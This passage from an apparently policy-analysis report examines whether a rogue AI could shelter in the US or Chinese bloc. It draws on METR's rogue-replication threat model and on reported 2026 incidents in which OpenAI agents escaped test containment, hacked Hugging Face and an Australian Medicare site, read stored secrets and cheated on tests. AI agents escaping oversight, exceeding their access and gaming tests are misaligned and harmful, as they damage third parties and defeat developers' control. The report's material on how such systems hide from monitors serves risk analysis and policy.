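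The two governments' common interest in keeping AI under control allows a more hopeful reading. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of AI systems that might not follow human intentions. China's framework for AI safety, revised in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks to prevent. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledge that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they still want the two governments to make a habit of talking before the first crisis. The calculation that included Beijing's doubts about an American call supports their view, because the value of the call depended on what had happened on earlier calls.

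Although both governments have an interest in keeping AI under control, each may still leave the other to commit its chips to the defence. In Washington, Xi also mentioned the misuse of AI by people alongside the loss of human control. Those dangers call for different information, because a government investigating misuse would want to know who gave the orders, while one facing a rogue AI would need to know where copies of the AI were running.

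Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials also value the talks for what they expect Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send officials who know little.

Chinese commentators have been cautiously positive. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw September's working groups and military contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship. The caution seems justified, because almost every step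 so far has come from a meeting between Trump and Xi. A personal quarrel between them, or a successor with other priorities, could stop the process before the channel has any staff.

Officials in the two capitals also disagree about who should write the rules. Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, and was also ready to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Bessent wants American practices to become the global standard. Beijing might reject a definition of an incident simply because Washington had drafted it alone. A jointly written list of examples would take longer to produce, but a Chinese duty officer would be more likely to follow it.

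### From peacetime conduct to a crisis

Peacetime conduct is a fairly good guide to the first hours of a crisis, because governments begin with the contacts, rules and habits they already have. American and Chinese officials have no published plan for dividing defensive work between their data centres, so they would have to invent one while working out what was attacking them. Export rules that took months to write would still be in force when the crisis began.

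An agreed channel may also fail when it is needed. The American and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country in February 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Chinese officials said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The balloon threatened nobody's survival, so China risked little by refusing. Refusing to talk might be far more dangerous if a rogue AI were involved, but the Chinese government might not know that in the first days.

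How the two governments behave in peacetime is a poorer guide to what they would do after the danger became obvious. In 1940 the United States had no agreement to send trucks to the Soviet Union, but a year and a half later Roosevelt was sending them. A rogue AI that damaged both countries could similarly lead Washington to lift its chip limits within days. But it could also strike when relations were worse than they are now. The current trade truce expires in January (Sedensky 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*), and a crisis over Taiwan could end the talks.

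The agreements are weak evidence of either government's intentions because they require each to give up so little. A government that meant to help in a crisis would sign a promise to exchange warnings, and so would one that hoped to learn about its rival's weaknesses. It would be stronger evidence if a government gave up something it would want to keep if it planned to exploit the other. For example, Washington could voluntarily tell Beijing about an escape from an American laboratory that the Chinese had not noticed, or the two governments could write an emergency exception into their export rules.

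## Evidence on whether a rogue AI could shelter in one bloc

Distrust might keep the two governments from fighting a rogue AI together, and it could also let the AI shelter in one of their countries. In the worked example, the AI gained far more from a fifth of China's chips than from China staying out of the defence. Nobody has documented a rogue AI sheltering in any country. The evidence comes from a threat model, the incidents of 2026 and what a government would gain or lose by hosting one.

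A government in either bloc could come to host a rogue AI in four ways. It might not notice the AI, because it does not look or because another government does not share what it sees. It might tolerate the AI, to avoid admitting a problem or to study the system. It might sponsor the AI in return for some advantage. Or it might blame its rival for the AI's acts and search in the wrong country.

| Route | What the AI would need | What the host would gain | What the host would risk | What would expose the AI |
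|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | A few hundred chips that nobody watches closely | Nothing | Theft and sabotage on its own networks | Unusual traffic, unpaid bills or a foreign warning |
| Tolerated | Officials who prefer delay to an admission | Time, and knowledge of the system | A larger outbreak, and the blame for it | Damage abroad, leaks or foreign spies |
| Sponsored | Contact with officials, and an offer they can check | Stolen secrets or hacking ability | Betrayal by the AI and retaliation by the rival | Use of the stolen material, or defectors |
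| Misattributed | Acts that resemble the rival's | Nothing | A clash with the wrong enemy | Server records, or a denial that the host believes |

### METR's threat model

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described in November 2024 how an escaped AI might survive without any government's help. Its *Rogue Replication Threat Model* begins with a model leaving its developer's control because someone steals it, its weights are published or it escapes by itself. The model then earns money, possibly by fraud, and spends it on chips to run more copies of itself. The copies must evade the authorities long enough to multiply and do serious harm.

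METR found no decisive barrier to rogue AIs growing to thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, each doing as much work as one person. It estimated that AIs that captured 5% of the proceeds of one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $30,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 10,000 H100s, half as many as the rogue AI has in the worked example. Millions of human-equivalents would be much harder to hide. If each needed one H100, even one million would need nearly as many chips as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

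METR expected the authorities to try to shut down a rogue AI's copies. After consulting experts, it judged that competent AI agents could probably keep most of their computers hidden. This argument does not depend on a friendly government, so it supports only the claim that a rogue AI could shelter in a bloc unnoticed. It would be weaker if every government inspected its large data centres and shared what it found.

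METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than dangers it considered more pressing, particularly AI that speeds up AI research inside companies. Such an AI already has access to a leading company's chips and does not have to buy its own. METR's later work has mostly concerned these systems. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans for the first comprehensive assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the industry. In May 2026 METR examined whether agents could start rogue deployments, which run inside an AI company without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* highlights the finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, and attributes this to training that rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find.

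### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's experience that summer suggests that a rogue AI's easiest shelter may be its developer's own data centre. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training left their first unauthorised message for one another on 12 May, and one reached the internet without permission on 26 May. A team at the company saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in the same system in early July did not understand what it meant. They had the system rebuilt and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it and found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

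The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. According to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI had attacked it, but did not name the source. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the two events a day later and made its role public on 21 July. Tracing the attack to its source therefore took nine days, even though the developer and the victim both had offices in the United States and neither had a reason to protect the agents.

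An earlier breach had crossed a national border. On 19 June an agent researching medical spending failed to get into one Australian health agency's private data, then broke into the Medicare statistics website mentioned earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on emails the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the event.

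Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations, and three other Australian government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, and expected to notify more, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 华侨网 (2026, *OpenAI承认其智能体入侵了多家合作伙伴*). Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

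OpenAI reacted much faster to its next escape. On 20 September an agent got past its network restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the training run after two and a half hours, according to 凤凰网's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). The shutdown mechanism failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI published an account after five days and, for the second time in less than three months, paused training of its most advanced models.

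None of these agents fully fits the definition of a rogue AI, because OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. The July agents were mainly trying to cheat on tests, and their models ran on chips OpenAI controlled. The incidents are better evidence about how quickly people notice and report an escape than about whether an AI could survive one.

Trump and Xi had agreed to the American-Chinese dialogue in May, before the incidents, which probably made it more urgent. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the shock gave leaders on both sides a reason to discuss loss of control. It recommends that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

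On 17 September, three days before Bessent proposed an alert system, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website in May and June. The agents had posted more than 10,000 messages there, including advice on getting around restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). The ministry's article shows that Chinese security officials take runaway American agents seriously, but how they would treat a Chinese one is harder to infer.

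### An AI that nobody notices

A hidden AI could run on very little hardware. The 20 servers in the 2024 calculation hold 160 chips, about one in 7,000 of the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A single batch of smuggled chips could be enough. But American planners who worry only about shelter in China are overlooking the larger hiding place in their own bloc, which has more than ten times as much compute as China. All the incidents described above also began at American companies.

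OpenAI's 15-minute alarm in September is encouraging, but it depended on monitors that OpenAI had built into its own training system. The owner of a rented server normally sees much less, perhaps only how much power and network capacity a customer uses. Outsiders sometimes catch what developers miss. For example, the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. When *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported the claim, OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

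The number of minor incidents makes a serious one harder to spot. CLTR, a British research centre, recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. An agency that received all these reports, about ten a day, would have to decide which to pursue before it knew how any of the cases would end.

Information also travels slowly between governments and companies that trust each other. OpenAI volunteered the warning to Australia, an American ally, but it sat in an inbox for a day and a half and took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. If Chinese analysts noticed a suspicious program on an American server, they might say nothing for fear of revealing how they had found it. The US government would face the same choice about a program in China.

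### An AI that a government tolerates

Governments have often delayed admitting a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. China reported the SARS outbreak to the World Health Organization in February 2003, about three months after the first known case. In both cases the harm crossed a border, which made it harder to stay silent. A rogue AI that attacked foreign networks would expose its host country in the same way, but one that quietly gathered resources would not.

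Officials might also want to study the system. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible, limiting access to them without destroying them. Stored weights do nothing by themselves, so quarantining them does not shelter the AI. A government would be sheltering it if it ran such a model in a laboratory, lost control of it and kept the experiment going because the results were valuable.

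Competition gives both governments a further reason to wait. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that China would not pause. Officials in either capital could reason the same way and keep a powerful but unreliable system running for fear that the rival would soon have one like it.

The host may sincerely believe it has the AI under control. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably see a rushed American model as the greatest danger and believe they have their own laboratories under control. It also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that "loss of control" has many different definitions in China. American and Chinese officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a system had gone rogue.

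The host would probably not tolerate this for long, since it would have strong reason to act once the AI damaged the host's own networks. But even a few weeks' delay could be harmful, because the AI is weakest at the start.

### An AI that a government sponsors

Some states have apparently left criminals alone in return for useful services, so a state might make a similar bargain with an AI. The July agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which is the kind of discovery intelligence agencies value. An AI that wanted to keep two rivals from cooperating could offer such flaws to one of them.

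But governments can increasingly get the same abilities elsewhere. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of its July agents. An intelligence agency could run such a model under its own control instead of trusting a system that had already disobeyed its developer. A rogue AI might be worth the risk only if it offered something much rarer, such as the stolen American model mentioned earlier.

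Using the reward would also help expose the arrangement. If Chinese hackers began using flaws that only the AI was known to have found, American investigators would look for a connection. None of the 2026 incidents involved a sponsor, and sponsorship seems the least likely of the four routes. But it would be the most damaging, because a government can give an AI far more compute than the AI could safely steal.

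### An AI that looks like the rival

A mistaken report about a rival can set off a military operation before anyone checks it. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it, according to a CNN investigation described by 虎嗅网. The Pentagon would not comment, and a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry claimed not to know about the matter.

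CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent met He. 虎嗅网 infers that the near miss led to the proposed incident channel, but neither government has confirmed a link. No AI had escaped, so the case isn't evidence of how a rogue AI would behave. But American forces did come close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI's mistake. If a rogue AI were attacking American networks from servers in China, a similarly mistaken report could lead investigators to pursue the Chinese military while the AI kept running.

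Attackers can also create false evidence on purpose. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled tools that North Korean hackers had used. Researchers at Kaspersky showed the next month that someone had forged one of the resemblances. But the United States took more than two and a half years, until October 2020, to charge six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

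### Attribution when everyone uses the same models

To identify an attacker, investigators usually compare its tools and habits with those in earlier attacks, trace the servers it used and who paid for them, and look for intelligence about who gave the orders. Downloadable models make tools and habits much less informative, because attackers in dozens of countries can run copies of the same model.

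Chinese models are now so widely used that finding one in an attack is little evidence of a link to China. Their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). American companies also use Chinese models.

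The formula used earlier for a call from Washington also shows how much information is lost. Suppose American investigators put the probability that the Chinese government is behind an attack at 20%, and think it would use a particular Chinese model 90% of the time. Finding that model raises the probability to 69% if 10% of other attackers use it, but only to 27% if 60% do. An American official who still relied on the old association between Chinese tools and Chinese hackers would be far too confident that the Chinese government was responsible.

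When an attacker's style is not enough to identify it, investigators may still be able to trace it through records of its activity. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face because it had such records for its own agents. If the agents had used a downloaded model, its developer might not have had any. Investigators would then have needed records from the computers running the model, which could be in several countries.

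Those computers might also hold records of the agents' instructions, which could show whether anyone had told them to attack. That would help distinguish a rogue AI from a government's weapon, although a government could delete or forge the instructions before handing the records over. The two governments need to share records to learn who is attacking, but each may refuse until it knows that the other is not the attacker. They could start by sharing the records of a single server, which would reveal much less than access to a whole network.

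Downloadable models also help defenders. *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, a model from China's Zhipu AI, after leading American models refused to help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. This is the closest known example of Chinese AI being used against runaway American agents. Hugging Face needed no Chinese chips and no decision in Beijing, because Zhipu had already published the model.

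### The case against shelter

Self-interest is a strong reason to expect both governments to act against a rogue AI on their territory, because the AI could easily reach its host's systems. OpenAI was in effect the host in July. Axios reported that the company's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that monitored its security. They also gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A government that knowingly ran such a system would risk the same happening to its own networks.

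Both governments have also insisted that people stay in control. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control". Goldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that neither Beijing nor Washington wants to be responsible for a disaster it could have avoided. These statements count against the idea that either government would sponsor a rogue AI. They are weaker evidence that neither would tolerate one, because an official who believes the AI is under control can keep it running without contradicting these statements.

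A rogue AI would also find it harder to hide in China because companies there have too few chips and Beijing takes a close interest in how they use them. The rogue AI in the worked example, with 20,000 H100-equivalents, would need about a quarter of Huawei's site at Horinger, and customers would soon complain about the missing capacity. An AI running on 160 chips would cause no such shortage, so scarcity does more to limit a hidden AI's size than to prevent its survival.

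All of this assumes that officials know what is happening, and they may not. In July the people leading OpenAI's response did not understand what one of their teams had seen weeks earlier. A national government would depend on reports from many companies, and local officials in either country might hold back bad news.

A warning from the rival state might not help. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust as one of the obstacles to the proposed alert system. Before the September talks, Chinese state television wanted a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". If Washington warned Beijing that a Chinese model had escaped, after accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the aim was to get a competitor shut down.

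How much such a failure would matter depends on whether the AI hides unnoticed or has a sponsor. If the AI in the worked example hid on another 2,000 H100-equivalents in China, the ratio of the rest of the world's compute to the AI's would fall only from 949 to 863. If it had a Chinese sponsor and a fifth of the country's compute, the ratio would fall to 86. An unnoticed AI would therefore barely change the balance of compute, but the other defenders could not eliminate it without Beijing's help, however many chips they had.
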